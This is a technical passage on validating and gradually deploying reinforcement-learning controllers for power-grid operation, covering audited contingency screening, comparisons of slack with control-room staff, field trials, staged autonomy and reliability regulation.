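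An operator may not need to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made while the system runs can replace that proof, and demonstrates this on groups of robots and F-16 aircraft. On a grid, the equivalent backup would be a stored sequence of redispatch and switching orders that software has already tested against every listed outage. The controller could make a new move only if a tested sequence existed for the resulting state.

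### Auditing the outages that a screen skips

If a full sweep takes too long, an operator can use the linear screen to choose which outages to skip. The simplest way is to set a score threshold from historical data so that few of the outages below it caused overloads. Manoharan tested this method, allowing at most 15% of skipped outages to break a thermal limit. The threshold worked on the 300-bus grid, but on the 118-bus and 1,354-bus grids, 50% to 86% of skipped outages broke a limit once the grid was more heavily loaded than in the historical data.

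Updating the threshold as results came in didn't solve the problem. On the 1,354-bus grid under stress, every outage in one group caused an overload, but the screen predicted no overload for 97% of them. No threshold on the screen's score could separate those missed outages from safe ones.

Manoharan's alternative, audited selective verification, takes a fresh random sample at every operating point:

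1. The linear screen scores every outage by the worst overload that it predicts.
2. The software picks outages at random, ignoring the scores, and solves a full AC power flow for each. These are the audit.
3. It tries skip thresholds in order, starting with the strictest. For each one, it counts the violations among the audited outages that score below the threshold. It accepts the threshold if so few violations would be unlikely at a true rate above the budget.
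4. It stops at the first threshold that fails, and keeps the last one that passed.
5. It solves a full power flow for every outage that scores above that threshold, and skips the rest.

Suppose a grid has 268 outages and the audit covers 54 of them. The budget is 15% and the required confidence is 90%, so a threshold passes if the chance in the last column is at most 10%.

| Skip outages with predicted loading below | Audited outages below the threshold | Violations among them | Chance of so few if the true rate were 15% |
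|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 36 | 2 | 7.8% |
| 90% | 40 | 4 | 26% |

The software would settle on a threshold of 80%. If about 179 of the 268 outages score below that, it solves the other 89 and the 36 it audited, and skips the remaining 143. This saves 53% of the power flows.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the screen's accuracy or on past data, because the audit uses the operating point the controller has just produced. A poor screen only makes the software solve more outages. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, because otherwise each extra threshold would be another chance to pass by luck. With this rule, the procedure goes wrong only if it accepts the first threshold whose true rate is above the budget, which happens at most 10% of the time.

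### How well the audit worked

At a 15% budget, the share of skipped and unaudited outages that broke a limit was 1.2% or less on all three grids. The method saved 29% to 75% of the power flows. Stricter budgets cost more, as these shares of power flows solved show:

| Budget | 118 buses | 300 buses | 1,354 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 24% | 47% |
| 15% | 71% | 25% | 47% |
| 5% | 100% | 37% | 53% |
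| 1% | 100% | 100% | 76% |

The entries of 100% follow from the zero-failure rule. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes at least 230 samples with no failures, but the 118-bus grid has only 173 outages, so the software solves all of them. This is safe but saves no computation.

The cost on the 1,354-bus grid is probably 47% for a 15% budget, as two of the paper's tables show. A third table shows 23% for what appears to be the same setting, but that would mean a saving of 77%, outside the paper's range of 29% to 75%.

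Manoharan also tested a controller that ignored N-1 security and minimised generation cost on the 300-bus grid subject only to base-case limits. Under this controller, 61% of outages caused a violation, compared with 30% under a more conventional dispatch. With a threshold calibrated on the conventional dispatch, 16.6% of skipped outages broke a limit. The audited method kept this to 4.3%, but avoided only 16% of the power flows. An operator could treat a sudden rise in the number of power flows the check needs as a warning sign, because the controller has probably moved the grid to a less secure state or one where the screen works badly.

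The method's guarantee is much weaker than N-1 security. In the worked example, a 15% budget allows up to 26 violations among the 179 outages below the threshold. The audit found two of them, so as many as 24 of the 143 skipped outages could overload a line without breaking the guarantee. The violation rates in the experiments were far lower, but the N-1 criterion allows none. Manoharan presents the method as a way to prioritize checks where the rules don't require checking every outage, and suggests always solving the most damaging outages.

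The 90% confidence also applies to each operating point separately, so over a day of 288 five-minute steps, an average of up to 29 could exceed the budget. To be 90% confident about a whole day, the operator can divide the accepted 10% risk by 288. This raises the minimum number of clean samples from 15 to 50, which is practical on the larger grids.

The guarantee covers line outages and thermal limits, so the method wouldn't have caught the voltage problem in Spain. Manoharan writes that adding voltage would be straightforward in principle, since the audit already solves the full AC equations. No one has yet tried the method on a learned policy. The procedure is the same for any controller, but the savings may be smaller for a policy that learned to run lines close to their limits.

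### Measuring slack against the staff's own decisions

All these checks would pass a grid whose worst line would be at 99% of its limit after an outage. To find out whether a learned controller uses up spare capacity, an operator could give the controller and the control-room staff identical operating points and compare the results. The test might run as follows:

1. Draw operating points at random from recent years, and keep them out of the training data. Add a separate set of stressed hours, such as storms and maintenance periods.
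2. Return each case to the state it was in before the staff acted. The records already include their redispatch and switching, so the test should start from the market schedule, the forecast and the planned outages.
3. Let the controller act on that state. For the staff, use the decisions they made at the time, or ask them to work through the case in a training simulator.
4. Calculate the slack that each side leaves, using full power flows.

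Three measures cover most of what the staff would want to know. The worst post-outage loading is the highest loading ρ on any line after any listed outage. Deliverable reserve is the extra generation that could reach customers within ten minutes if the largest unit failed. Remaining corrective actions are the switching and redispatch options that would still reduce loading to a comfortable level after the worst outage.

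Suppose the staff run the three-line corridor at 170 MW and the controller runs it at 198 MW. The largest unit in the city produces 300 MW.

| Measure | Staff | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the N-1 line check | Yes | Yes |
| Worst post-outage loading | 85% | 99% |
| Reserve on other plants in the city | 250 MW | 210 MW |
| Reserve in the windy region | 200 MW | 500 MW |
| Room on the corridor with all lines in service | 130 MW | 102 MW |
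| Deliverable reserve | 380 MW | 312 MW |
| Actions that would bring loading under 90% | None needed | 2 |

The controller could cover the loss of the largest unit with only 12 MW to spare, compared with 80 MW for the staff. It holds more reserve in total, 710 MW against the staff's 450 MW, but most of that is behind the corridor. It also has only two remedies left after the worst outage, and it can use neither if both involve a substation that is in its cooldown.

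On the 300-bus grid, testing 1,000 operating points for both sides would take one processor core about three hours. This estimate includes every line outage, the loss of each of about 70 generators, and 100 candidate actions after the worst outage.

The operator should look at the worst few percent of differences in slack between the controller and staff, because the average could hide the cases that matter. A fixed limit is useful too, because staff can also run a grid with too little slack. If the limit is a post-outage loading of 95%, and the controller stays below it at 230 randomly drawn points, the operator can be 90% confident that the controller exceeds it in fewer than 1% of such cases. The test should also measure the room left before the upper and lower voltage limits, because thermal slack did not protect the Spanish grid.

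Slack also affects how to judge the controller's savings. Suppose power from the windy region costs $50 less per megawatt-hour than power from the city. The extra 28 MW on the corridor then saves $1,400 an hour. If the controller's total saving is $1,500 an hour, only $100 comes from better decisions, and the rest comes from running closer to the limit. The operator can measure this split by tightening the controller's limits until it leaves as much slack as the staff do, then comparing costs.

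Tests on single operating points show how the controller handles a grid that the staff have kept in good order, but not how its own earlier decisions change the grid. The operator therefore also needs a longer replay, in which the controller runs the grid through several weeks of recorded weather, demand and outages, and the operator applies the same measures at each step. If the controller's slack is similar to the staff's on single points but shrinks during the replay, its decisions are using up options that it will need later.

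The operator would have to repeat both tests after each retraining, because slack that came from training noise can disappear in the next version.

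## Field trials and the rules a learned controller would have to meet

An operator who has run the tests in the previous section still has to decide how much authority to give the controller, with little experience to guide that decision. As of December 2026, no grid company appears to have published a trial in which a learned policy switched lines or redispatched power stations on a live transmission grid without a person approving each action. Reinforcement learning does control real equipment elsewhere in the energy system, and a few grid companies have tested it on their own data.

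### Where reinforcement learning already controls equipment

Su and colleagues list the public cases, and each one involves single plants or buildings.

| System | What it sets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine tuner, from the Dubai utility DEWA and Siemens Energy | Turbine inlet temperature | In use on four turbines, with potential to cut emissions and seasonal retuning |
| DeepMind and Google, commercial cooling | Cooling equipment | Energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites |
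| TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company | Cooling in small data centres | Nearly 12% less electricity a year in pilot tests |
| SAB, one 15,000 m² building in northern Europe | Heating and ventilation | Spending on heating and ventilation down 54% |
| DeepThermal, four coal-fired plants in China | About 100 boiler settings | Combustion efficiency up by at most 0.31% to 0.52% within about an hour |

The most relevant safeguard is in an earlier DeepMind system that chooses cooling settings for Google's data centres every five minutes, the same interval as a step in Grid2Op. A local control system verifies each choice before carrying it out, much as a shield would.

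DeepThermal is the only case that Su and colleagues describe as explicitly using safe reinforcement learning. Its designers trained it on one to two years of plant records with a Lagrangian method, which Su and colleagues class as unable to guarantee that a controller stays within its limits. The experiments lasted 60 to 90 minutes. A controller that broke a limit once a month on average would get through a 90-minute trial without a violation 99.8% of the time.

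The review doesn't separate ordinary from safe reinforcement learning in these cases, on the grounds that any method in real use must already avoid violations, but a trial is supposed to test whether a method avoids them.

The results also transfer poorly to transmission grids. If a cooling controller performs badly, staff can restore the old settings and the damage stays in one building, whereas a bad switching action on the grid can start a cascade. Su and colleagues list core grid dispatch among the tasks for which safe reinforcement learning is currently unsuitable, because a learned policy may occasionally break a constraint and conventional optimisation gives stronger assurances.

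### Grid companies' own tests

The trial closest to live control took place in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a software prototype in the control centre of the provincial grid company. Every five minutes it exchanges data with the energy management system, the software that staff use to monitor and control the grid. Its agents choose actions in under 20 milliseconds to keep voltages in range and reduce energy losses without overloading lines. The evidence for its performance comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. These show that a policy can work with real data and keep up with it, but snapshots can't show how the grid evolves after the policy acts.

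Another Chinese study, *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), tested agents offline with operating data from the East China Grid. The agents adjusted the output of power plants to restore the frequency. Three of them solved every frequency problem but left overloaded lines in 68, 86 and 16 cases.

The most thorough test by a grid operator comes from New England. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, examined agents that correct voltages by adjusting equipment such as generators. Five of the seven authors work for ISO New England, which runs the region's transmission system. They tried to answer questions that control-room staff would ask:

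- **Does the agent cope with a wrong grid model?** The team trained agents on 14-node and 200-node grids with impedance errors of up to 20% on every line, then tested them on the correct models. The agents still fixed the voltages, usually in one action.
- **Does it cope with outages?** On ISO New England's own network model, which has about 3,400 branches after simplification, the team trained an agent with 20 selected outages of one or two components. It then faced ten new ones in 5,000 test scenarios and corrected the voltages in a single action every time.
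- **Does it move more equipment than necessary?** On the 200-node grid, the first version moved all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. A reward for leaving equipment alone reduced the number of movements.

The first result eases one of the worries about simulator errors, at least for voltage control. The outage tests are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only 30 outages on a grid with thousands of branches. The agent also acted only after each outage, so the tests don't show whether it would leave the grid ready for the next one. Its reward covered voltage but not line loading, the limit that the East China agents missed. Shi and colleagues ran all of this in simulation and describe practical deployment as "nascent".

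European grid companies have mostly contributed to research tools. RL2Grid, by Marchesini and colleagues, has co-authors from RTE, 50Hertz (a German TSO) and National Grid ESO in Britain, and is built entirely on simulated grids. The post-fault switching agents that LF Energy announced for September 2026 are a decision support tool, trained on a public test network rather than on any company's grid. The operator sees the line loadings on a map and can start an N-1 analysis from a control panel.

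### Forecasts, advice and optimisers described as AI

Many announcements about AI in grid operation concern systems that don't control anything. This matters for reliability because the operating reserve usually covers an error in a demand forecast, but a controller that makes an error may already have used up that reserve.

In Hangzhou, a Chinese city with 505 substations, the local grid company uses what it calls an AI dispatcher. *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*, a *Zhejiang Daily* report by 张, 张 and 张 (2026), describes its use during a heatwave in August 2026. When a 220 kV substation was at risk of heavy loading, a shift leader typed in the problem, and the system returned a load map, an analysis and a plan for supplying some of the demand by other routes. Staff then issued the orders. The shift leader estimated that this was at least half an hour faster than working out a plan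 by hand.

The company also says the system more than tripled the speed of dispatch and raised the grid's supply capability by 18.2%. The report doesn't explain how the company measured either figure, or what kind of AI produces the plans.

Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes a platform that a hydropower company launched in July for a 10 GW complex of hydro, wind and solar plants. The platform handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading, but the reported gains are in forecasting and planning. Work that took one to two hours now takes about ten minutes, and river inflow forecasts are around 5% more accurate.

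The same article covers virtual power plants, which pool many small resources such as car batteries. In Chengdu, AI is to schedule when cars charge and when they feed power back, within limits on range and battery level set by their owners. This is closer to automatic control, and a mistake with one car is harmless. But China's virtual power plants had 20.4 GW of adjustable capacity in June 2026, and if many of them ran the same faulty software, their combined errors could affect the whole grid.

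American grid operators use AI in similar ways. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as a way to improve forecasts and give staff recommendations. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, describes HyperQ, a tool PJM developed with Google's Tapestry project to check new power plants' applications to connect to the grid. HyperQ does not influence how the grid runs.

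The topology search that planners at two European TSOs are testing contains no trained policy, although it too is easily mistaken for a learned controller. Concerns about whether training carries over to a real grid therefore don't apply to it.

### What faster decisions are worth

Automation could save money by speeding up switching and avoiding some of the redispatch and wind curtailment that contributed to Germany's congestion costs, which were €2.9 billion in 2024.

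Responding faster to faults also lets a grid carry more power. Under corrective security, the three-line corridor from earlier could carry 240 MW instead of 200 MW, because its lines can take the higher load for 15 minutes. If they could take it for only two minutes, staff would probably be too slow, and only an automatic remedy would allow the extra 40 MW. But the grid would then be N-1 secure only as long as the controller worked, so the TSO would need strong evidence about how it behaves after faults.

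Much of the speed gain doesn't require giving up human approval, though. In Hangzhou, the half hour saved came from replacing manual analysis, and a person still issued the order. If approval takes two minutes, removing it would save another two. Some events are too fast for a person to approve a response. In the Iberian blackout, staff had no time to connect the reactors by hand, but a simple automatic rule could have connected them without any learning. Su and colleagues advise against safe reinforcement learning for relay protection, which must react within milliseconds to every type of fault, and say that emergency control needs a response within 100 to 300 milliseconds.

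The case for letting a learned controller act alone is therefore strongest for problems that unfold over several seconds to a few minutes and are too complicated for a fixed rule, and for routine adjustments too numerous for staff to approve one by one.

A controller's savings have to be weighed against rare failures. Suppose a controller cuts Germany's congestion bill by 5%, or €145 million a year, and a national blackout would cost €5 billion. One extra blackout every 34 years would cancel the savings, and a one-year trial would have about a 97% chance of passing without one.

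### From replay to limited automatic action

Su and colleagues propose starting in low-risk settings such as buildings, microgrids and demand response, moving on to dispatch and voltage control on regional grids, and only then to critical tasks such as frequency stability and restoring the grid after a blackout. Their roadmap covers where to use a controller. An operator also needs to decide how much authority it has in each place. A cautious sequence could look like this:

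| Step | What the controller does | Evidence that would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Runs a simulated grid through recorded weather, demand and outages | It meets the N-1 and reserve rules and keeps about as much slack as the staff did |
| Shadow operation | Receives live data and logs proposals that nobody carries out | Its proposals pass the operator's own security analysis through all seasons, on time and with faulty data |
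| Advice | Proposes actions that staff approve or reject | Staff reliably catch bad proposals, and their reasons for rejecting others no longer reveal new faults |
| Limited automatic action | Acts alone within a small, pre-checked range | No breaches, and every handover to staff or to the fallback works |

Shadow operation finds problems that a replay can't. Su and colleagues note that delays in sensors, communication links and computers can make a command arrive too late, and real equipment may not carry it out accurately. An operator can measure the delays in shadow operation by recording when each proposal would have reached the plant. Inaccurate execution only shows up once real commands go out, so Su and colleagues recommend that equipment acknowledge every instruction and that the system resend any that go missing.

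During shadow operation, staff continue to run the grid, so the controller's decisions never move the grid to an unfamiliar operating point. A year of shadow results without problems therefore can't rule out the controller-induced shift described earlier, and the operator still needs long replays in a simulator. A year also has only about a 10% chance of including a once-in-a-decade event.

The advice step depends on the staff as much as on the software. Suppose a controller makes 100 proposals a day and one in 1,000 is insecure. If staff catch 90% of the insecure ones, one gets through about every 100 days. If months of good proposals make staff less careful and they catch only half, one gets through about every 20 days. An operator can measure the catch rate by planting insecure proposals in a training simulator. It should also run the full N-1 analysis on every proposal, so that staff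 aren't the only check.

An operator can limit the first automatic actions to a range so small that even the worst decision within it is safe. Suppose the controller may change the output of each of three batteries by up to 20 MW. Line flows respond almost linearly to battery power, so the worst case lies at or near one of the eight combinations with every battery at one end of its range. Testing all eight against 268 outages takes 2,144 power flows, or about 26 seconds on one processor core at the speed measured on the 300-bus grid. If all eight pass with some margin, the controller can choose any outputs within the range until the next check.

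This wouldn't work for switching, because one action can redirect flows across the grid. Batteries, reactive power and transformer settings are better places to start. Both the Jiangsu prototype and the New England study dealt with voltage.

A retrained policy should go back to replay and shadow operation before it acts. At every step, it would be useful to track Su and colleagues' performance measures for real deployments, which include the rate of violations, the size of the worst one and how long reserve shortfalls last. Tracking the length of shortfalls would have exposed the missing reserve that SafeOR-Gym's safety cost leaves out.

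### Who answers for a breach

The American and European reliability rules make no exception for decisions taken by software. EU Regulation 2017/1485 requires each TSO to keep the grid N-1 secure. NERC's standards place the operating duties on transmission operators and the reserve duty on the organisations that balance supply and demand. If a learned controller left reserve stranded behind a congested line and the largest unit then failed, the balancing organisation would be responsible for missing the 15-minute recovery deadline. The standard doesn't bind the controller's supplier, though the balancing organisation might have a contractual claim against it.

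This makes field trials unattractive. In a white paper on testing new technology in the field, NERC acknowledges that utilities must keep the system reliable while managing substantial risks of non-compliance penalties. The paper avoids prescriptive answers, so a utility can't simply follow a NERC procedure to field-test a learned controller. Keeping the controller in shadow or advice mode avoids most of the legal risk, which may be one reason so few companies have gone further.

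NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, apply to systems that monitor or control the main North American grid, which would include a learned controller in a control room. A commentator at Energy Central points out that nearly all of these standards predate generative AI and contain no provisions for or against it, and reports that security specialists are already discussing how to change them to allow AI.

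### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the software itself, classing AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. The law firm DLA Piper gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products covered by certain EU product-safety laws.

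High-risk systems need risk management, automatic logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. For human oversight, staff must be able to understand, override and stop the system, but they don't have to approve every action, so limited automatic action could comply.

It is less clear which parts of a controller count as safety components. A shield almost certainly does, because its purpose is to prevent unsafe actions. A forecasting tool probably doesn't if staff review its output. A policy that chooses the cheapest of the actions a shield has approved is a borderline case, and a TSO would need legal advice on it. The postponement doesn't affect Regulation 2017/1485, so a TSO that introduces a controller before December 2027 still has to meet the N-1 and reserve rules.

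### Why operators are cautious

Khan rules out autonomous operation at PJM and writes that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". Dziho (2026) similarly calls AI a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, which oversees reliability standards in Texas. Texas RE rates AI as a moderate risk. The presentation lists four operational uses: forecasting demand, inspecting lines by drone, managing vegetation and rating lines according to conditions.

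The presentation also includes a small example of how high overall accuracy can hide important errors. A model that predicts which nodes of a local network are at risk of voltage problems was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 nodes at risk. Dziho built it for teaching, using a single snapshot of the network and no contingencies.

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools that support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). But New York regulators said in September 2026 that utilities' growing use of AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities there will have to report on their AI systems twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*).

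A report is only useful if the utility knows what its systems did. One expert told Wilden (2026), for *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This is one person's assessment and not a survey result, but the obstacle is serious because investigators need to establish who or what did each thing, and in which order, as they did after the blackout in Spain.

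For a trained policy, the first two parts are easy to fix. The simulated grid described at the start has a state of 538 numbers. Saving that state at every five-minute step for a year takes less than half a gigabyte, and a real grid with a thousand times as many measurements would still fit on a few ordinary disks. An engineer who has the saved inputs, the exact version of the network and the random numbers it used can rerun any decision and get the same action.

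Explaining why the policy chose that action is harder, because the answer is spread across the neural network's weights. The run-time check can supply part of the explanation if it records which candidates it tested, which contingency came closest to breaking a limit and how much margin remained. Those records would let a TSO show a regulator that an action met the N-1 criterion when the controller took it, even if nobody could explain why the policy preferred it.
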